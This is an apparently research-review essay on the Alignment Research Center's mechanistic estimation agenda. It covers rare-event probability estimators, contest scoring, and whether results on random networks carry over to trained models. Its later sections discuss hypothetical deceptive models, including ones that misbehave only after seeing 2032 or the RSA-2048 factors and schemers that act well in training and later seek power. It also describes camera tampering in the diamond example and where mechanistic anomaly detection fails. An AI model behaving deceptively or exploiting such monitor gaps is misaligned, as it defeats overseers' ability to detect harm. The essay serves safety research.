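Like ARC, AIcrowd obtained its reference values by plain sampling. Participants worked out the number of samples from the first layer, where the averages have an exact formula. The reference values for that layer have an MSE of about $6.77\times10^{-10}$. The variance of a first-layer activation is $1-1/\pi\approx0.68$, so the number of samples must be

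$$\frac{0.68}{6.77\times10^{-10}}\approx10^9.$$

Activations vary less at the last layer, so the noise is smaller. Plain sampling's Phase 1 score implies a variance of about 0.042, and therefore noise of about $4\times10^{-11}$. Two participants published noise estimates of $6\times10^{-11}$ and $2\times10^{-10}$, and nobody has resolved the difference.

This limits how large an advantage the contest could detect. A billion samples is about 15,000 times as many as the budget allowed, so an entry that used the whole budget couldn't appear more than about 15,000 times better than plain sampling. An entry that used a tenth of the budget or less could appear up to about 150,000 times better.

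None of the methods described above came near that limit. The errors of ednacob's Phase 1 entry and the leading Phase 2 entries were hundreds of times larger than the noise. Two other Phase 1 entries came much closer, with raw errors of a few times $10^{-9}$. At that level it is hard to distinguish a very accurate estimate from one that matches the random errors in the reference. No published technique could explain the two entries' scores, and both disappeared from the leaderboard in the final rescoring.

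### A few hard networks

Random networks of the same shape vary in difficulty. Across the 50 public networks in Phase 1, skye_nygaard's worst result was 14 times as large as the best. The hard networks therefore largely determine the average.

Part of the difference may come from scale. Unlike ARC's paper, the contest doesn't divide the error by the variance of the output, so a network with large activations looks harder than it is. Plain sampling's error grows by the same factor, so the ratio of two methods' scores on the same networks is more reliable than either score alone.

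The choice of networks can shift the scores considerably. Pepper compared the 50 leaderboard networks of Phase 1 with the full public collection of 1,000. Of 20,000 random selections from that collection, only 0.19% had an average error as low as the leaderboard set's. Hard networks missing from the leaderboard accounted for about 36% of the error in the full collection. Scores on fresh networks are therefore likely to be worse than the leaderboard scores, especially for entries that do badly on hard networks.

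Chance also affects results on a single network. When ely2sh rotated the same set of evenly spread directions to ten different orientations, the error on one network varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4. Small differences between entries on 50 networks may reflect a lucky orientation more than a better method. AIcrowd said it would use statistical analysis to choose the number of fresh networks for the final ranking, and add more if the leaders were too close to separate.

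The organizers were due to announce the Phase 2 winners on November 15, 2026, and had also promised a report comparing the submitted methods. Neither appears to have been published by early December.

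## Rare events, where guessing zero can beat sampling

Plain sampling is hard to beat at estimating ordinary averages but very easy to beat at estimating small probabilities. Suppose a network outputs 1 when some rare event happens and 0 otherwise, like ARC's catastrophe detector. Its average output is then the probability $p$ of the event. If $p$ is smaller than one over the number of samples, always guessing zero gives a lower mean squared error (MSE) than sampling.

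### Zero against ten thousand samples

An output that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has variance $p(1-p)$, which is almost exactly $p$ when $p$ is small. The two errors are therefore

$$\text{MSE of sampling}=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\approx\frac pN,\qquad \text{MSE of zero}=p^2,$$

and zero wins once $p$ falls below about $1/N$.

With $p=10^{-6}$ and $N=10{,}000$, sampling has an MSE of $10^{-10}$, while guessing zero has an MSE of $10^{-12}$, which is 100 times lower. In 99% of attempts, the event never appears in the samples, so the sampling estimate is also zero. In the other 1%, the event usually appears once, giving an estimate of 1/10,000, which is 100 times the true probability. Those few attempts account for nearly all of sampling's MSE.

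On the variance-normalized scale, guessing zero has an error of $p^2/p=p$, so it is as accurate as taking $1/p$ samples. This is a million samples here, and would be a billion if the event had probability $10^{-9}$. An estimator can therefore beat sampling by a large factor even if its output contains no information about the event.

A better test is relative error, the square root of the MSE divided by $p$. Zero always has a relative error of 100%, and sampling has one of about

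$$\frac{\sqrt{p/N}}{p}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{pN}}.$$

The event occurs $pN$ times on average in $N$ samples. In the example, $pN$ is 0.01, so the relative error is 1,000%. Reducing that to 10% would take 100 million samples. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) suggests on the order of $10^6$ samples for an event with probability around $10^{-5}$, which corresponds to a relative error of about 32%.

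Relative error is also flawed, because it can penalize a small overestimate more than a large underestimate. An estimate a thousand times too low has a relative error of 99.9%, while one three times too high has a relative error of 200%, even though someone worried about catastrophes would prefer the second.

### Three conditions at one in a million

The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a detector with three independent one-in-a-million conditions. Knowing this structure cuts the runs needed from about $10^{18}$ to about $3\times10^6$, but the estimate at the smaller budget is still very rough. Each condition is expected to appear only once, so each estimated probability has a relative error of 100%. Their product has a relative error of $\sqrt{2^3-1}$, or about 265%, which is worse than the 100% error from answering zero. Reducing the error to 30% takes about 34 sightings of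 each condition, or 100 million runs in all. Direct sampling would need about $10^{19}$ runs to do as well, around a hundred billion times as many.

The example assumes that we know the detector is a conjunction, that we can test each condition on its own, and that the conditions are independent over the chosen inputs. ARC allows for small random departures from independence that nobody could predict from the structure, but larger ones would make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose that on one input in $10^{12}$, a common cause makes all three conditions true. Each condition's own probability rises by only one part in a million, which is too little for 100 million runs to detect. But the probability of all three rises from $10^{-18}$ to $10^{-12}$, so the estimate is a million times too low. Sampling can measure the separate conditions, but we have to justify independence by understanding the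 model.

Hilton gives a more concrete version. A model behaves well until it detects signs that the year is 2032, and three of its neurons each respond to a different detail, such as the president's name. A tester who can't write a convincing newspaper from 2032 can still randomize the details. An estimator that reads the weights might then reveal that the model misbehaves if all three neurons fire, even if nobody has found an input that makes them do so. Drawing the details independently makes it more reasonable to multiply the neurons' firing probabilities. In the real 2032, however, all the details would be right at once, so a tiny probability on test inputs can matter.

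### The threshold experiment

Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on a simpler kind of rare event. They took random networks of width 256 with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if the pre-activation $z$ exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average activation of a neuron in that layer is then the probability that $z>3$.

This probability varies widely between neurons. In a very wide network of this depth, the neurons' mean pre-activations are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about 1.1, and each neuron's pre-activation varies around its mean with a standard deviation of about 0.89. If the pre-activations were Gaussian, a neuron with mean 0 would exceed 3 on one input in 2,700, and a neuron with mean $-1.1$ would do so on one in 500,000. Wu and colleagues sorted the probabilities into seven buckets, each spanning a factor of ten,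 and used 205 random seeds. For each bucket, they divided the root mean squared error by the root mean squared probability.

The compressed algorithm at order 3 used about as much compute as 5,695 samples, so guessing zero beats sampling when the probability is below about 0.00018. At probabilities 100 times lower, the algorithm's relative error was under 30%. Sampling with the same compute has a relative error of about 1,000% at those probabilities, and would need more than 6 million samples to reach 30%.

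That MSE is at least 1,100 times lower than sampling's, a far larger advantage than the factor of 10 to 100 that ARC measured for ordinary means at this depth. But answering zero already beats sampling by a factor of 100. The algorithm's MSE was at least 11 times lower than that of answering zero, which is a better measure of what it gained from the weights.

The experiment had four baselines:

- Plain sampling.
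- Always answering zero.
- Gaussian extrapolation: use samples to estimate the mean and variance of each final pre-activation, then return the probability that a Gaussian with that mean and variance exceeds 3.
- Cumulant extrapolation: estimate the third cumulant from samples as well, and use ARC's Hermite formula to correct the Gaussian answer.

For probabilities below $1/N$, cumulant propagation did best, followed by cumulant extrapolation, Gaussian extrapolation, guessing zero and plain sampling. The gap between the first two is the most informative, because both use third cumulants to estimate the tail, but cumulant propagation computes them from the weights and cumulant extrapolation estimates them from samples. Gaussian extrapolation did about as badly when it used means and variances from cumulant propagation, so most of its error came from assuming the distribution was Gaussian.

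Shape matters much more for rare events than for common ones. For a pre-activation $Z$ rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with third cumulant $\kappa_3$, the leading correction to the Gaussian answer is

$$\Pr[Z>t]\approx 1-\Phi(t)+\frac{\kappa_3}{6}\,(t^2-1)\,\Phi'(t).$$

Let $\kappa_3=0.1$, a slight skew. At $t=2$ the correction raises the probability by 12%. At $t=4.6$, where the Gaussian estimate is about 2 in a million, the correction multiplies the probability by 2.6. With $\kappa_3=-0.1$ the formula gives a negative probability at the same $t$, so the correction is too large to trust there.

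This probably explains why the method eventually fails. It beat every baseline until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$, or about 2 in 100 million. Wu and colleagues report that at small enough probabilities, no method significantly outperformed guessing zero. At a probability 10,000 times smaller than $1/N$, plain sampling's MSE is 10,000 times that of guessing zero, so a comparison with sampling alone would have hidden the failure.

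### Rare outputs of small transformers

ARC had tried rare events on trained networks first. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) used transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. Such a model reads a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The rare event was that a token chosen in advance received the highest logit.

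The inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or random fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently. For nearly every model and distribution, Wu and Hilton picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as estimated from a reference run of $2^{32}$ (about 4 billion) samples. The methods they tested had a budget of roughly $2^{16}$ (about 65,000) model calls, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

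Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If an input is 1,000 times more likely under the new distribution, an event on that input is given a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased, but it is useful only if the method finds inputs that trigger the event. Both methods used gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit. ITGIS adjusted each position in the input separately. MHIS changed one token at a time in a random walk, so it could find combinations of tokens that jointly raise the logit.

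The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the network's activations or logits and estimates the probability from its tail. The simpler one, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), worked much like ARC's later Gaussian baseline. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) sampled activation vectors from the end of the network, split each into two uncorrelated parts, and assumed the parts were independent. It could then combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, turning 65,000 samples into 4 billion synthetic ones. Sorting let it count the successful combinations without listing them all.

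QLD's gain depends on how much each of the two parts contributes to the event. If both contribute equally, an event with probability $10^{-8}$ takes around $10^4$ samples to detect. If only one part matters, it takes $10^8$, the same as plain sampling.

To score an estimate $q$ of a true probability $p$, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

$$\frac pq-\ln\frac pq-1.$$

The loss depends only on the ratio between the estimated and true probabilities, so the rarest tokens count as much as the others. It is larger for underestimates than for overestimates. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and an estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, testing each token with a formula fitted without it. As a stand-in for plain sampling, they used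 the single constant that best fitted the true probabilities.

| Average loss (lower is better) | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best on average, followed by QLD and then GLD. All four methods beat the constant that stands in for plain sampling, though GLD barely did. The constant is harder to beat than zero because it is based on how rare the tokens typically are. Even the best average scores are about as bad as overestimating every probability tenfold.

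More samples improved QLD, but its performance levelled off below that of importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that its presumption of independence caused the shortfall. The parts in the three-conditions example are already known to be independent, whereas those in QLD were only known to be uncorrelated.

They still favored methods that don't need to find the event, and gave a theoretical case in which importance sampling fails. If a model computes the cryptographic hash SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. But we can easily estimate the output's probability as $2^{-256}$ by treating the hash as random. According to Hilton, ARC went back to simpler networks because of this combination of theoretical promise and disappointing results.

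### Newer work on rare events

The ranking of methods on these transformers depends on how the score treats overestimates. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused ARC's benchmark without the fitted adjustment, which requires already knowing the probabilities. Importance sampling then often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to overestimate. They designed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

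They also tested a new method based on splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. For example, an event with probability $10^{-6}$ can be split into six levels, with one in ten of the activations that reach each level passing it, so no stage involves anything rarer than one in ten. At each level the method discards the activations that fall short, copies the rest and moves the copies at random. When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat QLD on the 1-layer and 4-layer models and roughly tied with it on the 2-layer one. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, QLD won because its errors were mostly overestimates. The new method takes more compute than QLD, and it explores a distribution fitted to the activations, so some of the activations it finds may not correspond to any real input.

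The reference values are imprecise for the rarest tokens. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, so its reference value has a relative error of about 48%.

Other researchers have moved to full-size chat models, where the randomness is in the model's responses to a fixed prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that importance sampling matched brute-force estimates of the probability of harmful responses with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report estimating probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples, a sample size at which plain sampling would have a relative error of about 450%. But their brute-force estimates used 10,000 samples, which would include only one harmful response on average at a probability of $10^{-4}$.

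Liu and colleagues keep sampling from the original model but pause it partway through its responses. They copy unfinished responses that seem likely to produce the rare event, drop some of the common ones, and adjust the weights so that the total probability stays the same. A response with weight 1/1,000 might become ten copies with weight 1/10,000 each. The model's internal activations help decide which responses to copy. If the activations predict the rare event poorly, the estimate becomes noisier but remains unbiased, which cumulant propagation can't guarantee.

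In the threshold experiment by Wu and colleagues, cumulant propagation clearly beat both plain sampling and guessing zero. The experiment did not include importance sampling or splitting, which are standard methods for rare events and suit Gaussian inputs well. Nobody has yet compared cumulant propagation at equal compute with a sampler designed for rare events.

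## From a win on random networks to claims about real models

A network with random weights does nothing useful, so ARC's results on such networks matter mainly for what they suggest about trained models. An argument from one to the other needs at least five premises:

1. A network's expected output can stand in for quantities people care about, such as a loss or the probability of a catastrophe.
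2. Somebody can write down a formula for the distribution of the inputs.
3. Accuracy on average over random weights is evidence of accuracy on a particular trained network.
4. A mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network will do far better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure.
5. A good estimate reflects a grasp of why the network behaves as it does.

### From an average output to a loss or a catastrophe

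The mean of one output neuron is already a very simple expected loss. Wu and colleagues point out that any other loss with a formula that depends only on the output is easy to add, because the estimator can treat it as one more activation function. Most real losses also depend on the input, because they compare the output with the right answer for that input. Estimating these losses takes more work, and Wu and colleagues have done it only for a simple case in which one network learns to imitate another.

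A catastrophe detector is much harder. The Alignment Research Center imagines a group of language models deliberating about whether an output is suspicious. The model and its detector together form one computation that returns 0 or 1, so its expected output is still well defined. But the estimator also has to analyze the detector, which may be larger than the model it checks. It also needs a precise definition of a bad outcome. Winer calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

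David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, later set out his doubts about the agenda in three posts, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he gives an example of what an estimator would eventually have to do, which is to estimate the probability that a chatbot given ten random English words writes at least 100 words and ends with a threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how anyone could add them up. He reports that ARC usually replies that the estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows" about the probability, but after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what that meant.

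### Inputs without a formula

ARC's published algorithms need a formula for the inputs. Wu and colleagues suggest that formal descriptions are possible for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments, but we have only examples of the messages people send to a chatbot.

Winer proposes learning the input distribution from the examples and then analyzing the network mechanistically. This allows some generalizing from samples, which ARC otherwise forbids. He justifies this exception by arguing that training has optimized the network's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, while nothing has optimized nature that way.

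In his simplest case, the input is a single number from a Gaussian with a known variance, say 1, and an unknown mean $m$. We have $T$ examples and want the average of $f(X)$. Sampling averages $f$ over the examples. The alternative averages the examples themselves to estimate $m$, then calculates the expected value of $f$ for a Gaussian with that mean. For large $T$, the two squared errors are about

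$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}[f(X)]}{T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\mathbb E[f'(X)]^2}{T}.$$

The second error is never larger than the first, because the squared average slope is the first term of the Hermite series for the variance. If $f$ is a ReLU and $m=0$, the errors are $0.34/T$ and $0.25/T$. If $f$ returns 1 when the input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, the second error is about 69 times smaller.

These gains depend on the inputs being Gaussian. If they aren't, the calculated answer can stay wrong however many examples we have, while sampling approaches the right one. Tail probabilities, where the gain is largest, are also the most sensitive to a wrong assumption about the distribution. Winer writes that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data. One possible workaround is a generative network that turns Gaussian noise into realistic inputs. This provides a formula for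 the inputs, but the estimator then has to handle the generator too, and the generator is itself trained on real data.

Matolcsi objects that some of the relevant facts aren't in the network. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is $8\times10^{-12}$, but unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too. ARC holds that the estimator has to account only for correlations that the model represents. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but concludes that a company can't use such estimates to learn how often its chatbot will misbehave by accident, since that information usually isn't in the model either.

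He also asks where explanation should stop. The language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the network explains that any further. But if an estimator is allowed to take this fact as given, without further explanation, it might also be allowed to take as given that a model behaves well whenever we test it, and so fail to detect a model that behaves well only in tests.

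In 2025, ARC had no clear way to decide which facts an explanation can take as given. It now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation and to take only facts about the data as given, preferring simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact that occupies a tiny part of the model. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a preference for simple facts would exclude it. This is better than having no dividing line, but ARC can't test the approach until it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

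### What random weights say about trained ones

Both the theorems and the experiments average the error over Gaussian weights. If a fraction $p$ of random networks meet some criterion, their average error can be up to $1/p$ times the overall average. A criterion that one network in a thousand meets could therefore cancel a thousandfold advantage over sampling, and training selects far more strongly than that. An estimator that does well on random networks might still work on a trained one, but a low average error over random weights doesn't guarantee it.

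The Alignment Research Center expects its present algorithm to have trouble with trained networks, because certain high-order cumulants may matter much more in them than the low-order ones the algorithm tracks. Suppose three neurons each output $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and training has made the third equal to the product of the first two. Every pair is uncorrelated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would give a probability of 1/8 that all three are $+1$, when the true probability is 1/4.

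Third-order cumulants would reveal this connection. If one neuron were instead the product of nine others, revealing the connection would take tenth-order cumulants, and a wide network has far too many of those to store. But an estimator that was given the identities of those ten neurons would need only one extra number.

ARC hopes to supply information of this kind as "advice". It compares its plan to a proof by induction, in which a random network is part of the base case and needs no advice. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each gradient step so that it still fits the slightly changed network. ARC doesn't yet have such an algorithm. The comparison also leaves out that these updates would be approximate. A valid step in a proof can be repeated forever, but small errors in the updates could build up over a long training run.

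Wu and colleagues suggest one form the advice could take, borrowing the phrase "structure versus randomness" from the mathematician Terence Tao. Instead of treating the weights as purely random, the estimator would treat them as a structured part, which training selected to reduce the loss, together with a random part. They leave the details to future work. In the simplest imaginable case, training adds one pattern to a random matrix $R$:

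$$W=R+uv^\top.$$

If the previous layer has activations $a$, every neuron $i$ now receives the shared signal $s=v\cdot a$, multiplied by $u_i$. If these contributions are of order 1, so are the covariances between neurons, which are only about $1/\sqrt n$ in a random network. Cumulant propagation can then no longer ignore higher powers of the covariances. But an estimator given $u$ and $v$ could hold $s$ fixed, treat the rest as random, and then average over $s$, which is a single number. For a real network, the hard part would be finding the structure, and Wu and colleagues think finding it will probably require a record of the training.

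### Attempts on trained networks

Wu and colleagues have used their estimates to train a network. Cumulant propagation gives a differentiable estimate of the loss, so gradient descent can reduce it directly. In an experiment they call *mechanistic distillation*, they trained a student network of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, both with four hidden layers. Training on the mechanistic estimate worked well but was slightly less efficient than stochastic gradient descent using about the same number of FLOPs per step.

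Their tentative explanation is that the estimator has good guarantees only for random networks, and the student stops being random as it learns. The narrowness of the networks may matter just as much, since cumulant propagation also does badly on random networks of these widths. The experiment can't separate the two causes. The teacher was also random, so the student had no learned structure to copy. The experiment therefore shows that training on these estimates is possible, but gives little evidence of how well they would work on a network that has learned something complicated.

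According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and others had already trained small models in a similar way in 2022, in settings such as MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They summarized the inputs by separate cumulants for each class and concentrated on means and covariances. This is some evidence that low-order statistics can be good enough to train on, at least for easy tasks.

ARC has begun its theoretical work on trained weights with networks that have one very wide hidden layer, where the first layer of weights is random and the second is trained. It wants an estimator that matches sampling for every possible second layer, on average over random first layers. ARC doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work here, because the second layer could make high-order cumulants larger than low-order ones.

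The new approach approximates the final pre-activation by a polynomial in the inputs and calculates its cumulants from the coefficients. A small example shows what this involves. With independent standard Gaussian inputs, take

$$f=x_1x_2+x_2x_3+x_3x_1,\qquad g=x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ have mean 0 and variance 3. But the third cumulant of $f$ is 6, because its terms link up in a loop, while $g$'s is 0. In general, each cumulant is an infinite sum over all the ways terms can link up.

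The estimator would receive the coefficients as advice. If the hidden layer has more neurons than the number of samples the estimator must compete with, the advice has room for all the needed coefficients, and ARC believes it can learn them alongside training. Adding up the sum is harder. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force is fast enough. For layers that are merely large, ARC reported substantial progress in November 2025 but no complete solution, and acknowledged that the algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. Even a full solution would cover only networks with one hidden layer and mostly random weights.

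AlgZoo, by contrast, consists of fully trained but tiny recurrent networks and transformers, with between 8 and 1,408 parameters each. ARC has worked longest on the ones trained to find the second-largest number in a list.

| Parameters | Numbers in the list | Network's accuracy | ARC's estimate compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Much better |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About equal |
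| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No competitive estimate |

The smallest network divides its inputs into a few regions and is linear on each, so ARC could check the regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. For the 32-parameter network, ARC used approximate symmetries to shorten the calculation and produced two estimates that use different amounts of compute. It also learned enough to build a better network by hand that is 99.99% accurate. For the 432-parameter network, checking region by region is infeasible.

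ARC published that network as a challenge, and readers have since worked out more of what it does. One found that four of its neurons closely follow a simple formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another described how the network encodes positions as points along a spiral. ARC asked whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, using correlations deduced from the weights instead of observed in experiments. The second reader replied with a more detailed analysis but has not yet produced the estimate ARC wanted.

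### From matching sampling to far exceeding it

Sampling can't measure the probability of a rare catastrophe, and an estimator that only matched sampling on trained networks might not be able to either. ARC therefore needs its methods to do far better than sampling on trained networks.

This doesn't follow from the matching sampling principle, which allows an estimator to have the same error as sampling everywhere. ARC argues that on a highly structured network, an estimator that isn't allowed to extrapolate from samples can match sampling only by using the structure. The more of the network's behavior the structure determines, the less there is left to check, and the larger the advantage over sampling should be. ARC adds that this requires the target error not to be too tiny.

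There is little evidence for that reasoning, though it is attractive. Results on random networks can't support it, because those networks have no learned structure and ARC's gains on them come from their width. The 10-parameter network fits the prediction very well, but the advantage had already disappeared at 32 parameters, where there is presumably more structure. ARC's researchers analyzed these networks largely by hand, however, and a good algorithm might find structure they missed. The prediction remains largely untested until someone has such an algorithm.

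An accurate estimate could also be useless because the probability is too small. Matolcsi repeats an old example of Christiano's, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored, and then attempts a takeover. Somebody will factor the number one day, but until then, a test input with randomly guessed factors would contain the right ones with a probability below $10^{-300}$. Even a perfect estimator would return a number too small to influence training. ARC acknowledges the problem and thinks it will need more sophisticated methods, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution.

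ARC has another argument for training on mechanistic estimates, which would hold even if they saved no compute. If a dangerous event is very rare, the samples used in stochastic gradient descent may never include it, and then the model can't learn from them to avoid it. A mechanistic estimate could give the event some weight in every training step. The model would then use more of its capacity to avoid the event, possibly at the expense of its other abilities. This requires estimates that are reliable for rare events in partly trained networks.

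### What a correct average leaves out

In AlgZoo, ARC defines an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its loss. By that definition, making a good mechanistic estimate counts as understanding the network. But people usually want more from an explanation. As an extreme example, the average output of a tanh network without biases is always zero, by symmetry. An estimate of zero is exact and correctly justified, but it is the same for every such network, regardless of what the network does with individual inputs.

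The matching sampling principle reduces this problem by requiring one explanation to serve for many randomly chosen questions, but doesn't remove it, because a model can also contain information that never shows up in its output. The standard example comes from ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting at such information). A model predicts what the security cameras in a vault holding a diamond will show over the next hour. Sometimes it predicts that the diamond will appear in the picture because the diamond will still be there. At other times it may predict the same picture because somebody will tamper with the cameras.

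Suppose the predicted picture shows the diamond in 99% of cases. The average is 0.99 whether the diamond is really there each time or a thief has faked one picture in ten. No estimate of the output, however accurate, can separate these possibilities, because the outputs are identical and only the computation that produces them differs.

ARC's proposed next step, *mechanistic anomaly detection*, would use the explanation behind an estimate as well as the estimate itself:

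1. Collect cases in which the diamond definitely stayed in the vault.
2. Find an explanation of why the model predicts pictures of the diamond in those cases.
3. For each new case, check whether the same explanation still accounts for the prediction, and raise an alarm if it doesn't.

The same check might catch a model that behaved well in training only so that it would get a chance to do harm later. The check would need an explanation that separates the different ways the model can arrive at an output. An estimator could have a very low mean squared error without providing such an explanation, so beating sampling doesn't directly measure progress on this step.

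Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* argues that nobody can say what should count as the usual explanation. Suppose a thief attacks with tiny robots, and an honest AI guarding a diamond defeats them with robots of its own. The diamond stays in place, but for a reason that never occurred in the original cases. Matolcsi expects that even an unfamiliar type of drill might set off the alarm. ARC agrees that there would be false alarms, though others there expected them only in more outlandish situations. If the usual explanation is defined too broadly, the method could miss a scheming model, which might behave well in training and attack later for the same underlying reason, to gain power.

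ARC's answer to the false alarms relies on tampering being fragile. If an honest guard carries out only half of its actions, the thief may get the diamond, but all the cameras will then show an empty vault. A tamperer that carries out only half of its actions may leave one camera showing the diamond and another not, so inconsistent pictures would indicate tampering. Matolcsi considers this a clever idea but gives a case where it fails. If the thief is trying to tamper with the cameras and the guard is protecting them, removing half the guard's actions also produces inconsistent pictures, and the test wrongly flags an honest guard. ARC acknowledges this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote.

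ARC has also studied an easier version, in which an anomaly has a clear definition. A slow, trusted model gives the correct answer to every question, and a faster model usually agrees with it. The task is to detect when the fast model disagrees, without running the slow one. Matolcsi doubts that even this is feasible in general. A strong chess network and an exhaustive search of all possible games often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

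By 2026, ARC had made little progress on this step. Winer writes that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically precise conjecture, and that he "can't even begin to articulate" how the method would work. Many of his colleagues are still optimistic, but they have mostly set anomaly detection aside while they try to explain why models get a low loss.
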